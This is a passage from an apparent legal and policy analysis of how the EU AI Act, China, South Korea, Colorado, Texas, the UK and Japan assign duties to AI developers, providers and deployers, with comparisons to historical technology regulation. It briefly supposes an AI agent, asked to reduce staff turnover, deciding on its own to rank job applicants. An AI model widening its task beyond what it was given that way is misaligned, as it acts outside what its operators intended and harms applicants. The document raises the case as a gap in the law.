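Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using controls the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets an interview. The classification depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment, which Schnurr notes gives vendors a strategic choice. Assessing a wide range of settings takes the vendor more work at the start but leaves its customers free to adjust the tool, while assessing one narrow configuration means customers may have to pay for the next assessment.

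### What the Digital Omnibus changed

When a customer becomes the provider, the company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. The original Article 25(2) described this help in general terms, as necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept those words and added that the original provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

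The Omnibus also added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of finable offences. Most offences on that list carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law.

The original provider can still avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The old text expressly exempted such a provider from handing over documentation, and the new text also exempts it from cooperating with the new provider. This addition may make little practical difference, because the old exception already covered the whole paragraph. But a longer list of duties, with fines attached, gives companies a stronger reason to use the exception.

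Read literally, the exception also cancels the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. A company would then remain responsible for a use because it had forbidden that use. That would be a strange result, and a court would probably look for another reading.

Article 25(4) contains a separate duty with no such exception. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of things a supplier might supply, making clear that the duty covers model developers. Schnurr asks whether a company that has ruled out high-risk uses under Article 25(2) could still have to provide help under Article 25(4) when a customer builds its system into a high-risk product, a question the Omnibus leaves open.

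### The recruitment tool as a marketed product

Suppose that the model behind the recruitment tool took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

The developer has all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk. These duties would be much the same if nobody used the model for hiring, and none specifically requires the developer to test how the model ranks applicants. The developer's link to recruitment is its written agreement with the software firm.

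The software firm has the most duties because it is the provider of a high-risk system. It must look for risks such as discrimination and reduce them, check the data it uses, test the tool's accuracy, and design it so a person can oversee the rankings. It must then assess the tool, register it in an EU database and keep monitoring it after sale.

The employer is a deployer, so it must use the tool as instructed, assign competent people to supervise it, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. An applicant can ask the employer to explain a decision based on the tool, and can complain to a regulator. The notice to applicants deals with one weakness of relying on discrimination law alone, since a rejected applicant no longer has to guess whether software was involved.

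If the tool gives lower scores to people who took time off to raise children, the software firm has to deal with the problem even when the cause is in the developer's model. The firm can demand information under the written agreement, delete career dates from the CVs, or switch to another model. Applicants benefit from having one company responsible for the whole product. But the software firm must answer for a model it cannot inspect, and a small firm may have little power to negotiate the agreement with a large developer.

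In Schnurr's version, the company builds its recruitment tool on a finished chatbot that it accesses through a programming interface, and it becomes a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. A company that builds on a model alone becomes a provider by selling its own system. Both companies have the same duties, but the chatbot's supplier can use the exception in Article 25(2), while a company that supplied only a model falls under Article 25(4), which has no such exception.

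In this chain, the AI Office would supervise the model, and a national authority would supervise the software firm and the employer. If the model's developer or another company in its corporate group sold the recruitment tool, the AI Office would also supervise the seller, but the employer would remain under the national authority.

### An employer ranking applicants with a general chatbot

Now suppose there is no software firm. A recruiter uploads 200 CVs to a general chatbot and asks for a ranked shortlist, although the chatbot's terms of service forbid using it for hiring.

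If the chatbot company has clearly and consistently ruled out this use, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, while remaining its deployer. The employer must do everything the software firm did, including the conformity assessment, as well as supervise the system and inform applicants. Under Article 25(2), the chatbot company does not have to give the employer documentation, testing access or any other help. It keeps only its ordinary duties for the chatbot and the model.

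The employer could hardly complete the assessment. It can test the chatbot's answers on sample CVs, but it cannot document the system's design, which it has never seen. In practice the Act makes this use unlawful, though it does not expressly ban it. That seems fair to a large employer that read the terms and ignored them, but it is harsher on a company with ten staff whose office manager thought the chatbot would save a few hours.

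In 2023, Gebru and colleagues objected that a disclaimer could pass all liability from the developer of a general-purpose model to its customers. The Act partly answers this objection, because no disclaimer removes the developer's duties for the model. But the objection still applies to the finished system, where a clear enough prohibition on high-risk use moves the high-risk duties to the employer.

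However, the prohibition has to be genuine. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. For example, if the chatbot's website shows a recruiter sorting CVs, the chatbot company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only a deployer. The employer's duties therefore depend on another company's marketing, even though the recruiter does the same thing in both cases.

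The guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, takes a view less favourable to employers. It argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides its specific use and so defines its intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under that definition, the provider sets the original purpose, though an employer can change it.

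The employer could not avoid the high-risk classification by having a manager read the shortlist before deciding whom to interview. According to Mondaq's account of the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether it is high-risk.

The Act's treatment of more ordinary uses is less clear. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. HR employees still rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. The Act exempts a listed system that only does preparatory work for an assessment, if it poses no significant risk. It does not exempt systems that profile people, and a table comparing candidates may come close to profiling. If such uses made the company a provider, many employers would become providers without noticing, which Schnurr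 thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of keeping duties proportionate to risk.

Enforcement is difficult in these cases because few people know what is happening. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that repurposes a system to notify the original provider, and a chatbot company with many customers can hardly monitor every use. It is also unclear who would supervise an employer that becomes a provider through Article 25. The AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also developed the model, but it generally has no power over deployers outside the maker's corporate group, and such an employer doesn't clearly fit either description.

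### When the duties begin

The duties on employers do not apply yet. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 25, start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some 2026 papers still give the original dates. The Commission can therefore fine the developer over its model for 16 months before anyone has the Act's high-risk duties for the recruitment tool. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply during that time.

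Sources also differ on when the EU adopted the Omnibus. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which publishes EU laws, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) both give 16 June as the date the Parliament adopted its position. The Council's decision followed on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

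Some recruitment tools will still be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties after December 2027, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A software firm could therefore put a tool on sale in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged for years with no high-risk duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The exemption is less useful for AI than for lifts or boilers, since few firms can leave an AI product unchanged for long. Firms could face costly disputes over whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design.

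### Systems that nobody gave a purpose

Article 25 depends on someone having decided what a system is for. Suppose a company connects an AI agent to its email and personnel files and asks it to reduce staff turnover. The agent concludes that some recent recruits were a poor fit and starts ranking new applicants by how long they are likely to stay. Neither the company nor the agent's provider intended it for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25's rule on changed purposes "not well-suited" to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

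According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend high-risk status to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help establish that the agent is high-risk, but not who its provider is. The problem is also smaller when the instruction is more specific. A company that tells an agent to fill a vacancy can expect it to compare applicants, so a regulator could reasonably treat the instruction as a choice of purpose.

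Combining systems creates a different problem. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as its original assessment allowed, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor used in testing, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified either system, so Article 25 assigns no new provider, although the hospital's equipment as a whole has become more dangerous. A long series of small updates to one system could have a similar effect, so Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification, while acknowledging that this would add to companies' costs.

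In ordinary cases, it makes sense to give the duties to the employer that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, because it is the only company that knows about the change. If the chatbot company kept the duties, it would have to watch all its customers or build for every use on the list. The test for substantial modification also draws on existing EU product law, so it has a precedent. A Commission notice on that law allows a manufacturer to reassess only what a modification has affected.

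Schnurr asks for guidance with worked examples of changes that do and do not count, like the existing guidance for software in medical devices, and does not propose scrapping the design. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle many of the questions about cut-offs, retraining and HR assistants. But guidelines can only interpret the word "purpose", and an agent that sets its own task may need a different rule.

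The Omnibus contains one rule that could be adapted for agents. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to generate such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for agents would make the provider responsible if an agent foreseeably ranked job applicants and lacked reasonable safeguards against doing so, whatever task the customer set. The rule works for intimate images because the forbidden output is narrow and easy to recognise. But a capable agent could foreseeably end up performing most of the uses on the high-risk list, and its provider would need safeguards for each.

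## How other jurisdictions divide duties between developers, service providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act defines a role for almost every company between a model and the people it affects, which few other governments have done. Some hold one company responsible for most of what happens, and others leave the division of duties to guidelines, existing regulators or the courts.

### China: whoever offers the service

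China has no general AI law. A group of scholars drafted one in 2024, but Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, considers it unlikely to be adopted. Chinese regulators have instead issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They put nearly all duties on the provider, meaning whoever uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China. Providers include companies that sell access through a programming interface, but not companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

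In China, the service provider is legally responsible for the service's output as the producer of that content. It must use training data and base models from lawful sources, stop any unlawful output it finds, and retrain or otherwise correct the model. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Some of these duties concern training, but they apply to whoever offers the service, so a small firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is responsible for training data it never saw. The model's developer has the same duties only if it runs a public service or sells access to the model itself. Large Chinese developers usually do, so the developers without these duties are mainly those that only publish their weights.

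An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not offer it to the public, so the measures don't cover the employer. Its duties come from China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them and refuse a decision that a machine makes alone.

### South Korea: protecting the employer from the software

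South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses one term, "AI business operator", both for companies that develop and provide AI and for companies that use another firm's AI to provide a product or service. Their duties depend on three triggers.

In South Korea, an operator that offers generative AI must tell users so in advance and label the output. An operator that offers "high-impact" AI must also manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists ten high-impact areas, including health care, hiring and loan assessments, and the government can add more. An operator must also assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if the system was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art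 technology and poses broad, significant risks. According to Park, no Korean model had reached the compute threshold by early 2026.

The Act's wording suggests that a company using AI in its own business is an operator. The Ministry of Science and ICT feared that this would burden every industry, so in its guidelines it interpreted the term as covering companies that build or resell AI products, and treated the businesses that buy them as "users". Most of the Act's duties protect users, so this interpretation affects who is protected. Park applies it to a hiring tool much like the one in the recruitment example. The software firm has to protect the employer, but the employer has no duties under the Act and the applicant is not a user. Only the Act's impact assessment concerns the people a system affects, and operators are merely required to "endeavour" to carry one out.

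Park objects that job applicants, unlike employers, cannot protect themselves by contract. Environmental law, by comparison, protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, whether or not they bought it. The ministry's reading also gives software firms duties that only the employer could perform well, such as monitoring how the tool treats applicants. Park is a participant in this dispute, having sat on the presidential council that called for changes to the Act and led a group whose draft became the prototype for those changes. The criticism is still hard to answer, and the ministry partly concedes it in its guidelines, which recommend that operators also consider affected people who are not users.

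The guidelines also narrow the Act by counting hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated. A hiring tool could therefore fall outside the high-impact rules if a recruiter reads the shortlist, whereas in the EU this would not exempt it. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's Article 25 for companies that change a system's purpose. The guidelines do not make clear whether a general-purpose model can itself be high-impact.

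South Korea may change how its AI Basic Act divides these duties. The presidential council has asked the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" in the Act and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would require developers to add machine-readable labels to AI-generated content and service operators to add visible ones. The ministry has suspended the Act's fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for at least a year and investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

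### Colorado: the seller informs the employer, who informs the applicant

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

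Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact and report discrimination to the attorney general. Legislators dropped all of these duties (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and reconsider decisions.

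Colorado's rules cover software that materially influences a decision about someone's access to a job, a loan, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by ranking candidates. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with California's privacy rules, which take effect on the same day but cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's rules, but not California's, would apply to a ranking tool if a recruiter properly reviewed each ranking and had the authority to reject it.

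In Colorado's act, "developer" covers whoever sells the decision-making system, or a component meant for one, so in the recruitment example it is the software firm. The company that trained the model is usually not a developer. If it makes a general-purpose model and does not know that the firm has built it into a hiring tool, the act does not count it as one.

The software firm must give the employer a description of the tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, with instructions for monitoring it and reviewing its output. It must also report significant updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to ask for more information. The applicant can then correct factual errors and, where "commercially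 reasonable", have the decision reconsidered by a trained person with the authority to change it.

The software firm and the employer could both comply fully without the applicant or anyone else finding out why the tool penalises career breaks. The firm has to describe the training data only "to the extent known", and the employer has to identify the tool and the sources of personal data only as far as the firm has supplied that information.

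The act is stricter about liability for discrimination, which it divides according to fault. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the software firm 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The firm owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. If the firm is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the $60,000, because the act does not itself make the employer liable for the whole sum. The firm is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the firm intended, marketed or configured it to be used.

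Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties to inform and reconsider. The final rules were still pending on 26 October 2026, when the attorney general's office held a public hearing on a draft. The office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replies that this statement does not bind the office. The Chamber asks for at least 12 months after the final rules before the first duties take effect.

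### Texas: answering for intent

Texas dropped more duties than Colorado did. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, omits the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments that an earlier bill, HB 1709, would have required. The Act keeps the distinction between developers and deployers but places much the same prohibitions on both. Neither may develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

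The intent requirement makes it fairly easy for a company to know whether it is complying, but it excludes most of the failures that worry supporters of duties along the supply chain. If the recruitment tool marks down parents because of a pattern in its training data, nobody intended the result. Under the Texas act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, does not by itself prove intent. The applicant would have to rely on other discrimination law. A developer also has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

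### The United Kingdom and Japan: no new binding division

The British government's 2023 white paper, which Park quotes, promised to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications". Existing law therefore determines who is responsible. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications answers to the financial regulator, and a company that processes applicants' personal data answers to the data protection regulator. A model developer answers to a regulator only for activities the regulator already oversees, such as the use of personal data in training.

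The UK government acknowledged in 2021 that regulating AI by context could produce contradictory rules in different sectors and overlapping demands on companies. Four regulators had formed a group in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital issues, but coordination does not help when a problem starts with a developer that none of them supervises. The government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025. In 2026, Park still listed the UK among the countries that regulate AI by context.

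Japan's 2025 Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology is mainly about promoting AI. It requires businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful incidents and give advice, but it contains no fines. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, divide responsibilities between developers, providers and business users. Developers should attend to data and testing, providers should build safe products and explain their limits, and business users should stay within the intended use. This division fits the recruitment example better than most of the binding laws do, but an employer that ignored its part would break no AI-specific rule.

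| Jurisdiction | Developer | Service provider | Deployer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Has duties mainly if it also offers the service | Answers for output, training data and labelling | No separate role in the generative AI rules | Offering generative AI to the public |
| South Korea | Safety duties for the largest systems; shares high-impact duties | Notices, labels and high-impact duties | None for internal use, on the ministry's reading | Generative AI, high-impact use, or 10^26 FLOP with further conditions |
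| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines | Developing, providing or using AI in business |
| United Kingdom | Existing law only | Existing law for its sector | Existing law for its sector | The regulated activity |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Usually none for a general-purpose model | Documents the system and reports updates | Notifies, explains, corrects and reconsiders | Material influence on a listed decision |
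| Texas | Must not build AI for banned purposes | Same bans, as developer or deployer | Same bans; some must disclose AI use | Harmful intent; use by agencies or in health care |

### Harmful medical advice in an insurer's app

Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model's weights. A local company runs the model on its own servers and sells a health insurer access to it. The insurer builds the model into an app for customers. One customer describes chest pains, and the app recommends rest. The customer is having a heart attack, and the delay in treatment causes lasting damage.

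**In China,** the insurer is answerable because it offers the service to the public, and the local company probably is too because it supplies the model through a programming interface. The 2023 measures forbid providers to endanger people's health and require them to take steps to make output accurate. The authorities could order both companies to correct or suspend the service, but the customer would have to seek compensation under civil law. The foreign developer has no duties under the measures because it offers no service in China. The regulator protects against poor foreign models mainly at an earlier stage, through 2024 technical guidance that told providers to build only on models filed with the authorities.

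**In South Korea,** the insurer is an operator because it provides an AI service to its customers. The customer is a user, and so has more protection than the job applicant did. The insurer must disclose that the app uses AI and label its answers, but neither step makes the advice safer. Duties to manage risk and arrange human oversight apply only if the app is high-impact. The ministry's guidelines include health services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene, and the app seems to be one of these. But the ministry has also said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify.

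Even if the app qualified, the insurer might not have to do much. Under the Act's enforcement decree, a company using AI does not have to take separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*. That makes sense when the developer designed the product for medical advice, but here the developer may never have heard of the app. A foreign operator must appoint a Korean representative only if it passes a threshold for revenue or users or has already been fined under the Act, so a small developer that gives its weights away may have nobody in the country to contact. The ministry is also holding back on investigations, and the customer's injury might not be serious enough to prompt one. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports criticism in November 2026 that the Act lacks adequate procedures for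 assigning responsibility and compensating victims when AI causes an accident.

In Colorado, probably nobody would be responsible under the new act, even after January 2027, because advice to rest is not a decision about the customer's access to insurance or treatment. The act also excludes chatbots that only give information or recommendations, if nobody intends or markets them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

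The result would be similar if the app had refused to cover a hospital visit, which is clearly such a decision. The act treats an insurer's insurance business as compliant if the insurer is subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms. It also exempts health insurers covered by federal health privacy law, and the companies that handle data for them, from most of its provisions. Those companies would include the local host.

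The customer could still sue the insurer or the host under ordinary negligence or product liability law, which the act leaves in place. But the act's rule for dividing fault covers only discrimination, so a court would have to divide the blame among the insurer, the host and the developer without that rule. Colorado has passed a separate act on conversational AI services, HB 26-1263, which may suit the case better. The attorney general's office is drafting the rules for both acts together.

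In all three places, the developer is the hardest company to hold responsible. In China, it would become a provider if it stopped relying on the local host and sold access to the Chinese public itself. Colorado's act would still not require it to make the advice safe.

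## What the regulation of earlier technologies shows

Perault writes that governments "have long regulated technology based on how it's used, not how it's made". This is true of several important technologies but false of many others, including one of Perault's own examples. People who want the law to deal only with uses of AI think this history justifies leaving developers out. If the claim were true in general, a law on AI development would break with a tradition that seems to have worked.

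### Protocols, hammers and video recorders

Perault's best example is the internet, which depends on protocols, shared rules for how computers exchange data. TCP/IP governs how data travels between machines, HTTP carries web pages and SMTP carries email. Perault points out that US law put no duties on the development of these protocols but held people responsible for using them to break the law. One drawback of this freedom was that SMTP originally gave recipients no way to check who had sent a message, which made phishing easier. But email companies later added checks without any law on protocols.

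Perault's hammer is a simpler case. It injures one person at a time, and the attacker has to be there, so the police have a reasonable chance of finding the right person.

The US Supreme Court gave the makers of general tools some protection in 1984. Film studios had sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Court found that many owners recorded a programme only to watch it later, which was lawful. It ruled that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

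The Sony ruling gives AI developers only limited support. The Court was interpreting existing copyright law, not deciding what a legislature could require, and in 1998 Congress required makers of VHS recorders to build in copy protection. The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with users was at the moment of sale. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position, but one that runs the model on its own servers has continuing contact with its users.

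### Products with rules for both makers and users

For many other products, governments regulate both how companies make them and how people use them.

| Product | What triggers the maker's duty | Who has it | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Selling a new vehicle | Manufacturer | Driver licensing, traffic law, seat belt laws |
| Medicines (US) | Selling a new drug | Manufacturer | Prescriptions, with doctors free to go beyond the approved uses |
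| Chemicals (EU) | Making or importing at least a tonne a year | Manufacturer or importer | Bans and permits for particular uses |
| Personal computers (US) | Selling a device that can emit radio interference | Manufacturer or assembler | Operators must stop harmful interference |

The US government required seat belts in cars by 1968, but no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984, according to ABC17 News. Manufacturers must design new vehicles to federal standards and certify that they comply. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that these standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency is judging its own rules, and laws requiring people to wear seat belts account for some of the lives saved, since a belt protects only people who wear it.

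Drivers cannot redesign their cars' brakes, and employers cannot retrain the AI models they use, which is a reason to give the makers of both some duties. But testing a general-purpose model reveals much less about the products built on it than crash-testing one car reveals about other cars of the same design.

**Medicines.** A US manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025), the requirement for rigorous clinical trials followed the disaster of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it for other uses.

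An approved drug is slightly like a general-purpose model, because its maker does not control everything people use it for. But each new use of the drug is decided by a trained professional who has examined the patient and can lose their licence. When a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, nobody has a comparable role.

**Chemicals.** The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and provide data on its hazards. The EU can restrict particular uses, and companies need permission to use some of the most dangerous substances. A business that uses a chemical in a way its supplier has not assessed may have to assess the risk itself, much as Article 25 of the AI Act can give an employer the legal duties of a provider.

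Tonnage, like training compute, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a few kilograms of one substance can be more dangerous than a shipload of another. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, partly makes up for this by applying its permit requirement at any quantity. Similarly, the EU can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The comparison fails on stability, because a customer can change a model's properties by fine-tuning it, while a molecule has the same properties in every factory.

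**Personal computers.** A computer's circuits give off radio waves that can disrupt broadcasts. Until 1996, manufacturers therefore needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before marketing a new personal computer, although Perault writes that "no single law regulates how computers are built". In *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedures for Digital Devices* (1996), the FCC let companies test their own products and declare that they complied, which it expected to save the industry about $250 million a year. Computers still need one of these two kinds of authorisation before sale, according to *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* in eCFR, the online code of US regulations. The rules also cover use, since an operator must switch off an interfering device when the FCC says so, according to FindLaw's *General conditions of operation*.

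Perault could fairly reply that the FCC's rules concern one side effect and leave companies free to build computers that can do anything. But the rules still govern how companies make computers, because someone whose computer spoils a neighbour's reception probably doesn't know it, and the neighbour cannot tell which computer is to blame. A rejected job applicant has similar difficulty tracing the cause.

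The 1996 rules also made anyone in the US who modified an authorised computer responsible for its compliance. Under them, a company that assembled a computer from separately authorised parts did not have to test the whole machine. Skipping that test would be risky for AI, because a model and a database can each pass their own tests and still produce discriminatory rankings together.

### Encryption and crops

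In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, although Americans could use it freely at home. Exporters could get permission fairly easily if they limited the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all, and each extra bit doubles that number. But foreign companies could sell stronger products, copies of programs spread online, and businesses needed secure payments. In 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption at any key length, after a technical review.

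In a16z's January 2026 podcast, the firm's staff cite the encryption debates to support regulating uses. Encryption is a better precedent for their position than the hammer. The government restricted this general-purpose technology because criminals and foreign states might use it, then largely abandoned the restrictions. Open-weight models are just as hard to recall once people have copied them. But the worst outcome may be more serious with a capable model, because people can use it to learn how to do something new, whereas encryption conceals what they already know.

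A rule on making things can also target the wrong feature. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a law aimed at crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting chosen genes. Developers turned to changing genes at random with radiation and chemicals, which the law did not cover. A compute threshold carries the same risk if developers can build similarly capable models without crossing it.

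### Thirty years of limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the US system of export controls on fast computers, which can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a performance limit to certain countries. For years the government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike training compute, which is a total, MTOPS measures a machine's speed, but both are measures of computing power used as a proxy for danger.

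*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits up to 2002. The figures below from 1996 onward are for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced or in force | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones |
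| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to nearly 10^29 within a decade. Congress slowed the process by requiring the President to justify each change and then wait, at first for six months, before it took effect. On 1 February 2000, the administration confirmed that the July 1999 changes would take effect and announced the next increase.

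Officials kept raising the export limit on computer performance because ordinary products kept reaching it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so the 1996 limits would have covered many office machines. Common computers could still be useful for designing weapons, since engineers had designed the F-22 fighter using a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, which had about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced processors.

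The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly criticised how officials set the limits. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers had become uncontrollable. *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system "ineffective" because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The GAO also found that the President's justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses below the new limit. Of the 172, 47 had run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, which civilian buyers could now get without a licence.

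The administration defended the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such machines. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO again found that the government had not fully met the legal requirements for changing the limit.

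These audits do not show that the limits were useless. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis had found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had also told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to assemble. GAO warned that the increase would let countries buy computers that they had struggled to build. A limit that buyers can get around with some effort or expense may still delay them, though it will not keep the technology from them permanently.

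The government also tried regulating use. From 1996 to 2000 it set a stricter limit for military users than for civilian ones. This worked only if officials knew who had the computers. Russia evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM machines and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. An American computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. By January 2002, US officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers. The precedent is awkward for both sides of the AI dispute because the rule on machines kept going out of date and the rule on users was hard to enforce.

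In 2006 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS, its measure of computer performance. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS failed to distinguish specialised vector supercomputers, which mattered more for national security, from clusters of cheap processors. The new formula multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and an ordinary processor's by 0.3. A vector machine that performs 2 trillion operations per second would therefore score 1.8, above the limit of 0.75, while an ordinary machine of the same speed would score 0.6.

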